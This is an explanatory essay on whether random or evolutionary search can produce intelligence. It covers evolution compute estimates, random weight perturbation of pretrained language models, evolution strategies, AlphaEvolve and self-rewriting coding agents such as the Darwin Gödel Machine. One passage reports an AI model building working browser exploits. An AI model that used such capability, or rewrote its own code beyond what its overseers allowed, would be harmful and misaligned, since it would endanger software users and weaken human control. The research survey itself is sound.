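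Mills and colleagues agree that the dates of their five candidates fit Carter's model, with gaps averaging 0.84 billion years. But five dates are weak evidence, especially as researchers disagree about which events to include and some have proposed even spacing as one of the tests for inclusion. Carter originally proposed the model to explain our late arrival. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted it, but they have shown that our late arrival can be explained without it.

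If they are right about oxygen, the timing also supports the evolutionary argument better. Suppose the last stage in the evolution of human intelligence couldn't begin until 400 million years ago, and that the Earth stays habitable for another 1.1 billion years. Humans then arrived 27 per cent of the way through the available time. If that stage contained one hard step, 27 per cent of the planets that produce intelligence would do so at least this early. With two hard steps the figure would be 7 per cent, and with three, 2 per cent. Ordinary selection could therefore probably achieve most of what happened in that stage.

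Hanson's view doesn't defeat the argument either, since an engineer can skip photosynthesis and cells with a nucleus. The main worry is a lucky step that engineers can't skip. It might have happened in our recent ancestors, or much earlier, when the first nervous systems appeared, and neither the dates nor the clever animals can rule it out.

### The cost of running evolution again

Even if evolution needed no special luck, repeating it could take too much computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much by counting neurons. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, which they multiply by ten to include all other animals, giving 10²⁵. Simulating one neuron for one second might take about a thousand arithmetical operations with a very simple model, about one with a more abstract model, or up to ten billion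 with a very detailed one. They conclude that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year, though their inputs seem to put the lower bound at about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Those figures are speeds. Over a year, the published range comes to a total of between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

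Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a simpler estimate in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Sempere (2022) quotes it in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor since the first neurons was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, that makes 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ operations over about 10¹⁶ seconds. She gave this figure a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast.

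Today's training runs use far less computation than this. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any AI model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Many of the newest models have no estimate, so some may have used more. Cotra also considered the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, calls her "lifetime anchor". At her figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, this comes to about 10²⁴ operations.

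| What is counted | Total operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ |
| Training of GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Cotra's estimate is about 100 trillion times the computation used for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach 10⁴¹ in another 20 years. But the growth has depended partly on companies spending more each year, and their budgets are unlikely to keep growing fast enough for that long.

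An engineer wouldn't have to repeat all of evolution's work. Natural selection rewards reproduction, so intelligence evolves only when its reproductive benefits outweigh the extra food and slower development it requires. Much of the selection in our past acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom expect that avoiding such waste would save a great deal of computation, but they couldn't tell whether it would reduce the amount needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. Given that range, we can't say that the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeeds.

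Nuño Sempere objects that evolution would take more computation than simulating the animals alone, because neurons respond to what happens around them, so the animals' world has to be simulated too. A program that plays Go, for example, needs a board as well as a player. Sempere doesn't know how detailed the world would have to be. The computer game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, while a realistic planet could be beyond any present supercomputer. Cotra's total of 10²⁵ operations per second, spread over the Earth's surface, is about 2 × 10¹⁰ per square metre, enough to run something like Minecraft on every 25 square metres. Adding a world of that quality would therefore only double the total. But if every nematode needed its own detailed surroundings, the total would rise by many orders of magnitude.

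Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning could take less computation than a simulation of nature, and might work better. That seems plausible, but experiments in evolving programs from scratch suggest that choosing what to reward is difficult.

Luck also affects how much computation is needed. If evolution produces intelligence on a share p of planets with life, then a programmer who imitates it must simulate 1/p planets on average, just as in random guessing. If p is one in a million, Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations becomes 10⁴⁷. If p is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no computer could ever do it. So even with faster hardware, the argument from evolutionary algorithms has to account for observation selection effects.

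### What capable AI systems add to the argument

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, AI systems do many things that once required skilled people. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

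Developers built these systems without repeating evolution, training them mainly by gradient descent with a tiny fraction of the computation in Cotra's estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, better methods have also made each unit of computation about three times as effective every year, compared with the 1.3 times that Cotra assumed. So there was a route that needed much less computation than copying natural selection, as supporters of the argument from problem difficulty had expected.

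This evidence also has an advantage over our own existence, because no selection effect guaranteed that we would see it. Decades of research could easily have produced nothing that could write a program or prove a theorem, and people would still have been here to observe that. The systems count against *Computation complexity of AGI design*, since their developers didn't get them by taking a component out of the human brain. They also make it less likely that general reasoning depends on a subtle property of biological neurons, because artificial networks use much simpler units.

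Language models are much weaker evidence about whether evolution was lucky, because developers train them on enormous quantities of text that people wrote. If human intelligence were a fluke that happens on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, that text would still exist, and a network could still learn from it. Producing intelligence for the first time can be far harder than learning from people who already have it. Gradient descent also isn't a blind search, so its success doesn't show that random variation and selection would produce the same abilities, even with 10⁴¹ operations.

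The evolutionary argument was meant to answer whether engineers could build capable machines, and it matters much less now that such machines exist. On the narrower question of whether blind search can find intelligence with feasible resources, evolution is still the only example, and we were bound to observe it however unlikely it was. A system that evolved general abilities from scratch, without human data, would be much better evidence. So would signs of technology on other planets. Mills and colleagues expect these to be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps.

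## Random changes to networks that are already trained

A random search can start from a machine that already works, whereas evolution had to start without any intelligence. Several research groups have taken language models that had finished their general training, changed the weights at random, and kept the changes that raised the model's score on some task. These searches often succeed within a few thousand trials.

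Guessing all the weights of a language model would never work in practice. A model has billions of weights that have to work together, so the share of settings that produce a useful model must be extremely small. In 2001 Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio found that random guessing solved some of the standard test problems for neural networks, and took this as a sign that the tests were too easy. Gan and Isola (2026) argue in *Neural Thickets* that guessing also works near the weights of a large pretrained model, in this case because good candidates are common there.

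### How common better networks are

Gan and Isola take a model with weights θ and a score s(θ) on some task. They add a different small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ = 0.001. If ε stands for all these numbers together, the solution density for a margin m is

δ(m) = Pr[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Solution density is the probability that one random change improves the score by at least a margin m. It depends on the task, the margin and the size of the changes, so a model has no single solution density.

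Researchers tested random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 models, which had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Of 500 random changes to the smallest model, none matched or beat its original score on GSM8K, and 8 per cent did on Countdown. For the largest model, the figures were 64 per cent on GSM8K and 60 per cent on Countdown. These figures include changes that made no difference, but the share of changes that brought clear improvements, such as gains of five percentage points, also rose with model size.

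The changed models were mostly specialists. A change that helped with arithmetic might make the model worse at chemistry or at putting the sentences of a story in order. This specialisation was stronger in larger models. Gan and Isola describe a large pretrained model as surrounded by a "thicket" of such specialists.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Without training, none of 1,000 random changes gave a good continuation of a straight line. After training on a mixture of lines, waves and steps, the network often continued a line wrongly, but some random changes corrected it. After training on lines alone, it was already nearly perfect, and random changes didn't improve it. Varied training therefore seems to matter, though they don't claim to know exactly why thickets form in language models.

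A random change to billions of weights has a real chance of helping. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites a likely explanation from Qiyao Liang and colleagues, who found that when a pretrained model learns a particular task, only a few directions of change affect the score much. If only one direction mattered, half of all random changes would move the model the right way along it, however many weights it had.

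### Guess, select and vote

Gan and Isola turned this into a method called RandOpt:

1. Make N copies of the model and add a different random change to each.
2. Score every copy on a small set of questions with known answers.
3. Keep the K copies with the highest scores.
4. Put each new question to all K copies and return the most common answer.

Suppose one random change in a thousand gives a good specialist. With N = 5,000, the chance of finding at least one is about 99 per cent. But the search would find only five on average, so if K is 50, most of the voters would not be good specialists. For the search to find fifty on average, one change in a hundred would have to give a good specialist.

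RandOpt does not build on earlier trials, so all the copies can run at the same time. According to *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026), the main computation is generating N answers to every selection question during the search and K answers to every question afterwards. Gan and Isola used 5,000 copies, 200 selection questions and 50 voters, so the search required a million answers and each later question took 50 times the usual computation.

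They compared RandOpt with three established methods, giving each the same training computation. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that use gradient descent to make highly rewarded answers more likely. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question, while PPO trains a second network to predict rewards. The third method, evolution strategies, repeatedly makes random changes and combines them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for OLMo-3 7B Instruct, a model with seven billion weights.

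| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 (competition maths) | USPTO (chemical reactions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 | 82.9 | 60.6 | 27.2 |
| PPO | 69.0 | 88.4 | 63.1 | 40.2 |
| GRPO | 68.5 | 87.0 | 63.5 | 51.0 |
| Evolution strategies | 71.0 | 87.2 | 69.9 | 45.2 |
| RandOpt, 50 voters | 85.0 | 89.5 | 73.7 | 43.0 |
| Evolution strategies, 50 votes | 75.6 | 90.2 | 62.0 | 46.3 |

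In a separate demonstration, RandOpt raised this model's score on Countdown from 64.8 to 70 per cent in 3.2 minutes, using 2,000 copies and 200 GH200 chips. On networks without pretraining, RandOpt's results stayed near zero at every size, and it didn't help GPT-2, an early language model with 0.1 billion weights.

The comparison favours RandOpt, because PPO and GRPO gave one answer per question while RandOpt took a vote among 50. Voting helps the other methods too. With 50 votes each, PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies all reached about 79 per cent on Countdown. For the smallest Qwen model, voting raised evolution strategies from 42.6 to 61.2 per cent on GSM8K, well above RandOpt's 54.1. RandOpt also does much worse when it uses only its best copy. Gan and Isola use RandOpt to show that almost any method will work well enough once the pretraining is good enough, and they don't present it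 as a superior method.

Some of the improvement is only in how the answers are formatted. Gan and Isola examined the GSM8K answers of a Qwen model with three billion weights, which scored 86.7 per cent with RandOpt. The gain consisted of 19.0 per cent of the questions, which the original model had solved but in a format that the marking program rejected, and another 12.3 per cent, which it had got wrong. Formatting therefore accounted for about three fifths of the gain. Their main results give the same model a starting score of 79.8 per cent, presumably because the marking was more lenient, and on that basis the whole gain is only about seven points.

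### The same gains without changing any weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reran the RandOpt code and obtained similar gains. They then tested whether the gains came from better networks or just from varied answers. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. Dufour and colleagues left the weights unchanged and gave each copy its own fixed set of random bonuses and penalties, one for each token's score. Selection and voting worked as before.

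On MATH-500, this raised OLMo-3 7B Instruct from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while random changes to the weights reached 74.7 with the same number of copies. Even the selection step was often unnecessary. A vote over 50 answers randomly sampled from the original model gave 77.7 per cent on MATH-500 and 92.1 on Countdown, where RandOpt with 5,000 copies gave 91.7. Gan and Isola reported only 66.8 per cent on Countdown for sampling and voting with this model, so they seem to have compared RandOpt with a weak version of the simplest alternative.

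Selection matters more when the original model is poor. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights, sampling and voting reached at most 34.3 per cent on Countdown, compared with 37.4 per cent for RandOpt. The gap was larger on the chemistry task, but it is misleading because RandOpt raised the score to 24.9 per cent mostly by naming the most common type of reaction. Always naming that type would have scored 31.9 per cent.

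Dufour and colleagues argue that these gains aren't evidence of useful specialists near the pretrained weights, though they don't deny that such specialists may exist. They tested language models only up to seven billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola found the highest densities at 32 billion, so specialists might matter more in larger models.

### Evolution strategies on language models

RandOpt guesses once, while evolution strategies use what they learn from one round of guesses to choose the starting point for the next. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to every weight of models with up to eight billion weights. In each round they made 30 copies, added a random change ε to each, and scored them. They converted each score to a number Z, which is positive for copies above the average and negative for copies below it. The new weights were

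θ_new = θ + α × (1/30) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z₃₀ε₃₀),

where α sets the size of the step. If copies with an increase in some weight tended to score better than copies with a decrease, that weight goes up. Bad copies are useful too, because the update moves away from them. The variation is blind, but the step that follows it is not.

Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more for much smaller networks, so it was surprising that 30 copies were enough. On Countdown, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent, while PPO and GRPO reached at most 55.1.

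Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated part of this comparison with two small models and found GRPO slightly ahead on almost every task. The two papers' results differ mainly in GRPO's scores. For the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues reported at most 14.8 per cent on Countdown with GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues reported 56.4 per cent with GRPO and 53.0 with evolution strategies. GRPO's lead was larger for a Llama model with one billion weights, at 37.6 per cent to 15.2.

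Abdi and colleagues also found that when they trained the Qwen model on Countdown with evolution strategies, its score on HellaSwag, a test of older abilities, kept falling after the Countdown score had levelled off, and eventually dropped by about 10 per cent. With GRPO it stayed steady. GRPO left most weights almost unchanged, whereas evolution strategies changed nearly all of them, and the total change was about a thousand times as large. A population of 30 gives only a rough estimate of which weights matter, so much of each step is noise. That noise may do little harm to performance on the task being scored, but the search doesn't check whether it harms the model's other abilities.

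Larger populations reduce the noise. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, simplified the structure of the random changes so that a computer could test them together, in populations of up to 1,048,576. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions and with small enough changes, the average step approaches the gradient descent step as the number of weights grows. In a large network, then, an evolution strategy can estimate the slope by trial and error. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, refined the method and tested it on pretrained models with up to 14 billion weights.

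Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, using whole-number weights, which don't suit ordinary gradient descent. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of unseen text, compared with 3.58 for a more conventional network trained with a plain form of gradient descent (lower is better). So random changes can train a network without pretraining if each round builds on the last and the population is large. However, the model was tiny by current standards, and it learned from text that people had written.

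### Random edits compared with a model's own

In 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and edit them as if they were program code. One edit raised the small model's score on MATH500 from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the small model could edit its own weights this way. They showed it a list of its weight blocks, with some statistics and sample values, and asked for an edit, such as multiplying part of a block by a number. A separate program tried each edit on practice questions and kept it if the score rose.

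The model's best version improved from 11.8 to 62.2 per cent on GSM8K, and another version improved from 7.0 to 32.2 per cent on MATH500. Some successful edits changed only 16 numbers in the model.

To test whether the model was making informed choices, Ling and colleagues replaced it with a program that chose edits at random, under the same rules and with the same number of tries. On GSM8K, the best random search reached 32.8 per cent and the best self-editing run reached 31.9. On MATH500, self-editing reached 17.3 per cent, while random search found no improvement at first and reached 13.6 per cent with about 70 per cent more tries. The model's proposals were therefore somewhat better than chance on MATH500 and no better on GSM8K.

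There was little sign that the model understood its edits. One of its explanations was only a sentence about the price of a chair, copied from a practice answer. When Ling and colleagues listed the blocks in order from the first layer to the last, 62 per cent of the valid edits went to the first layer. That layer turned out to be a good place to edit, and the scores of 62.2 and 32.2 per cent came from runs with the ordered list. Ling and colleagues didn't run a random search under those conditions. One confined to the first layer would show how much of those results came from the order of the list.

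They also tried 352 random edits one at a time. On GSM8K, 24 raised the score by more than the usual range of variation between repeated tests, and 78 lowered it by more than that. The range leaves out the top 5 per cent of results, so about 18 of the 352 edits would have appeared to help even if none had any effect. Perhaps very few of the 24 were real improvements, but at least one was, because it scored 22.3 per cent on the full test.

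Random edits could help so much because the model had an unusual weakness. It often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and failed to finish about 90 per cent of its answers. Almost all the answers that an edit corrected were ones the original model had never finished. Any change that stopped the repetition could therefore let the model use mathematical ability it already had.

### Training on random rewards

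Chance can also enter through the reward. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improves some language models even when the rewards are unrelated to whether the answers are right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes other researchers' explanations for this and tests some of them.

The models may have already seen the test questions during earlier training, which could explain some of the gains but not all of them, because Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated problems. Shao and colleagues suspected that GRPO's limit on the size of each update might favour answers the model was already likely to give. Chen and colleagues rejected this and argued that more accurate models produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

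Mao and colleagues tested the last idea with two saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had switched to more carefully selected text with more tasks in it. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so neither had fewer mistakes to reinforce. With answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 4.5. With answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. Something in the later version itself must account for the difference.

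The best runs improve much more than the average. One run took the later version from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent. But identifying that run requires a test with known answers, so the selection reintroduces information about correctness. Training 16 models on coin tosses and keeping the best is another random search near pretrained weights.

Random rewards can improve a model's maths even when the training questions are meaningless. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 per cent. This suggests that the instruction brings out mathematical habits the model already has, and that random rewards sometimes strengthen them by luck.

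Earlier in pretraining, even rewarding correct answers made little difference. Later, rewarding correct answers worked, but random rewards still had only a weak effect and produced large gains only after the switch to selected text.

### What the earlier training contributes

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose an explanation that fits most of these results. They suggest that a pretrained model already has the abilities that later training seems to add, and needs only a small change to use them. To test this, they added one list of numbers to the output of each layer. The list was the same for every question, so it couldn't work out any answers itself. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent. LoRA, a standard training method whose effect can vary with the question, reached 74.5 per cent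 with roughly a hundred times as many adjustable numbers.

The push works only once the model has the ability. Gröger and colleagues tried it on saved versions of OLMo-2 7B. After nine billion tokens of pretraining, the push raised accuracy at sorting texts into categories from 57 to 86 per cent. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining reached about 105 billion tokens.

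On this view, a random change succeeds when it happens to give the right push. Gröger and colleagues tried 300 random changes at several sizes on each model and retested the best 20 on new GSM8K questions. In 12 of the 18 models, at least one of the 20 still beat the original, but on average only about a fifth of the 20 did. The others had probably been lucky on the questions used to select them. For other behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, random search succeeded more often when a wide range of pushes would work.

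Pretraining also accounts for nearly all the computation. Running a network takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes six, according to Gan and Isola's formula. Testing 5,000 copies of a model with seven billion weights on 200 questions, at 1,024 tokens each, takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pretraining OLMo-2 7B on 3.9 trillion tokens took about 1.6 × 10²³, more than ten thousand times as many.

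The search also adds very little information. The changes are random, so RandOpt gains information about the task only by choosing which copies to keep. Choosing one copy out of 5,000 supplies at most about 12 bits, and choosing 50 supplies at most about 400, the equivalent of 50 characters of plain text. That is too little to teach a model arithmetic, but it may be enough to select which of its existing abilities it uses.

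The earlier training therefore largely determines whether there are useful changes to find, and which of the many a search finds is a matter of luck. This dependence on earlier training also limits what random changes can achieve. Gan and Isola found that the gains levelled off as they tested more copies and larger models. They suspect that further progress would require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good candidates may again be too rare to find by guessing.

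## Evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes

Random changes to a trained network mostly bring out abilities it already has. Another kind of search leaves the weights unchanged and has a language model write programs, which an evolutionary algorithm then scores and selects. The variation is guided because the model has been trained on a great deal of code, so the changes it proposes have a fair chance of making sense. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), an early example by Joel Lehman and colleagues, used this approach to evolve programs that control simulated robots. FunSearch (2023) applied it to open problems in mathematics by evolving short Python functions. Google DeepMind (2025), which developed FunSearch, describes it as the first demonstration that language models can help discover new and provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem.

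### How AlphaEvolve works

FunSearch's successor is AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes the fitness function, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats this loop:

1. Draw a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
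2. Put them into a prompt with their scores, some instructions, and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. Ask a language model to improve the parent. It usually replies with passages of old code and the new code that should replace them.
4. Apply the changes and score the resulting program.
5. Add promising programs to the database, with their scores.

The database preserves a variety of programs instead of always returning the best one, so the search is less likely to get stuck on one idea. It does this by borrowing from two older evolutionary methods, one that keeps the best candidate of each of many different kinds and one that divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately. The system can also run new programs on easy tests before hard ones, so it wastes little computing on bad programs.

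FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of proposals, but they come from much stronger models.

### Matrices multiplied in 48 steps

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of 16 numbers. Each of the 16 entries in the answer normally takes four multiplications, for a total of 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

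Every method of this kind multiplies weighted sums of entries from the first matrix by weighted sums of entries from the second. Each entry in the answer is a weighted sum of these products. A method with 48 multiplications therefore has 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights, which must satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations for the method to work for every pair of matrices.

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that looks for these weights by gradient descent, and AlphaEvolve evolved that program rather than the weights themselves. The score depended on the smallest number of multiplications the program achieved and on how many of its random starts achieved it. Counting the starts gives partial credit, because a program that reaches 49 from more of its starts scores better even if it has never reached 48.

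The winning program resulted from 15 mutations. Some were changes an expert might have tried, such as a penalty that pushes the weights towards whole and half numbers. Others introduced chance by adding random noise to the weights and occasionally replacing some with random values. The evolved program found a method that multiplies matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The fitness function had rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, so the method is exact, and anyone can confirm it by checking the 4,096 equations.

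Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. The qualification "in this setting" matters because mathematicians already knew ways to use fewer than 49 multiplications that don't work on blocks, and a 47-multiplication method for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1. Methods like the new one are useful for large matrices because they work on blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the new method would use about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's over five rounds of dividing into blocks.

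### Results on other problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, most of which involve finding an object that is as large, dense or uniform as possible. It matched the best known object on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Some gains were tiny. One bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924, and the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counts thirteen mathematical problems besides matrix multiplication on which AlphaEvolve succeeded, compared with four for FunSearch.

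AlphaEvolve has had practical uses as well as mathematical ones. One rule it evolved for assigning jobs to computers recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, and faster matrix code it found cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, so the system has slightly sped up the training of later versions of the model it relies on.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones matter. In one version, the model always received the original program instead of earlier successes. Others left out the background information, used only a small model, or evolved one function instead of the whole file. All of these versions did clearly worse over three runs. This is good evidence that cumulative selection helped. But the tests covered only matrix multiplication and the sphere problem, and AlphaEvolve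 had already set records on both, so they don't show how much cumulative selection helps on a typical problem.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). It also found an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

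People did much of the work in these successes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months adjusting their problem statements and scores before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. Choosing what to reward was also the main difficulty in evolving programs from scratch, and a language model that proposes better changes doesn't remove that difficulty.

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had a wider range of practical uses. Jinju Hong of the news site DigitalToday reported that it had cut errors in detecting DNA variants by 30 per cent. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind also cites more accurate disaster predictions and, in simulations, more stable power grids. Other researchers have built similar systems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports progress on how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing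 a forbidden pattern. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that broke ten records for packing circles, for a total of $28.

The most striking mathematical results of 2026 were proofs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* credits OpenAI's Astra model with ten results, including a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which was a long-standing question in algebra. Evolutionary search is better suited to finding objects than proofs like these. A program can measure how densely circles are packed, but it is much harder to measure whether a partial proof is likely to lead to a complete one.

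### Changing only what one can prove

An AI system is a program, so this kind of search can also change the system running it. The search then needs a rule for deciding which changes to accept. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, a report first issued in 2003, proposes an extremely strict rule, under which the machine may rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formal statement of the goal. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber explains that the proof searcher systematically produces pairs of a possible rewrite and a possible proof that the rewrite will increase utility. Once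 it finds a valid proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. A rewrite can change any part of the code, and can even remove the proof searcher.

Before rewriting its code, the machine must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search for a different rewrite, not just that the new code is a little better than the old. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, so it can't get trapped by accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

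This guarantee depends on the axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can make a harmful change based on a valid proof. The machine must also ignore every improvement it can't prove, however well that improvement does in tests. Schmidhuber answers in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) that if no provably useful rewrite exists, "humans will not find one either". That is true of provably useful rewrites, but programmers constantly make changes that they can't prove are improvements, and many of those changes work.

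Proving that a change will help is especially hard for systems built on language models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests to an AI programmer. The tool sounds helpful, but it may confuse the model, and the only practical way to find out is to try it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues, including Jeff Clune, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools to work on software by itself. The language model never changes. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

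Its main test was SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix reported problems in real Python software. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Have a separate language model read the record of a task the parent failed and suggest one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. The strongest agents face another 140.
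5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The rule for drawing parents favours agents that score well and have few children. Let α be an agent's score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and n the number of its children that can edit code. The agent's weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the agents' weights. Agents with a perfect score are left out, since they have nothing to improve on the test. Suppose the archive holds one agent that scores 50 per cent and has four working children, and another that scores 20 per cent and has none. Their weights are 0.100 and 0.047, so the weaker agent still has a 32 per cent chance of being chosen.

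After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the best agent's score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace short passages, whereas the first agent had to rewrite whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

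Zhang and colleagues then tested altered versions of the system. One had no archive and always built on the latest working agent. In another, the original agent made every change, so improvements in coding ability could not lead to better self-modification. A third kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
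| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive clearly mattered, since the search made almost no progress without it. The evidence for self-improvement is weaker, because the gap of ten percentage points on Polyglot is only five tasks and Zhang and colleagues give a single score for each reduced version. But they repeated the full version three times on Polyglot, with an average of 40.7 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.3, so its score was not a fluke.

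The budgets were also unequal. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while runs without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. For the price of one full run, a user could have run either of those versions twice and kept the better result. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stops, and the version without self-improvement did slow down early.

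Some of the gains carried over to other language models. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved agent 59.5. They say that the Polyglot agent's improvements carried over too, but its lead over the starting agent was only 1.3 percentage points with one new model and 1.2 with another. Much of its improvement seems to have been specific to the model it evolved with.

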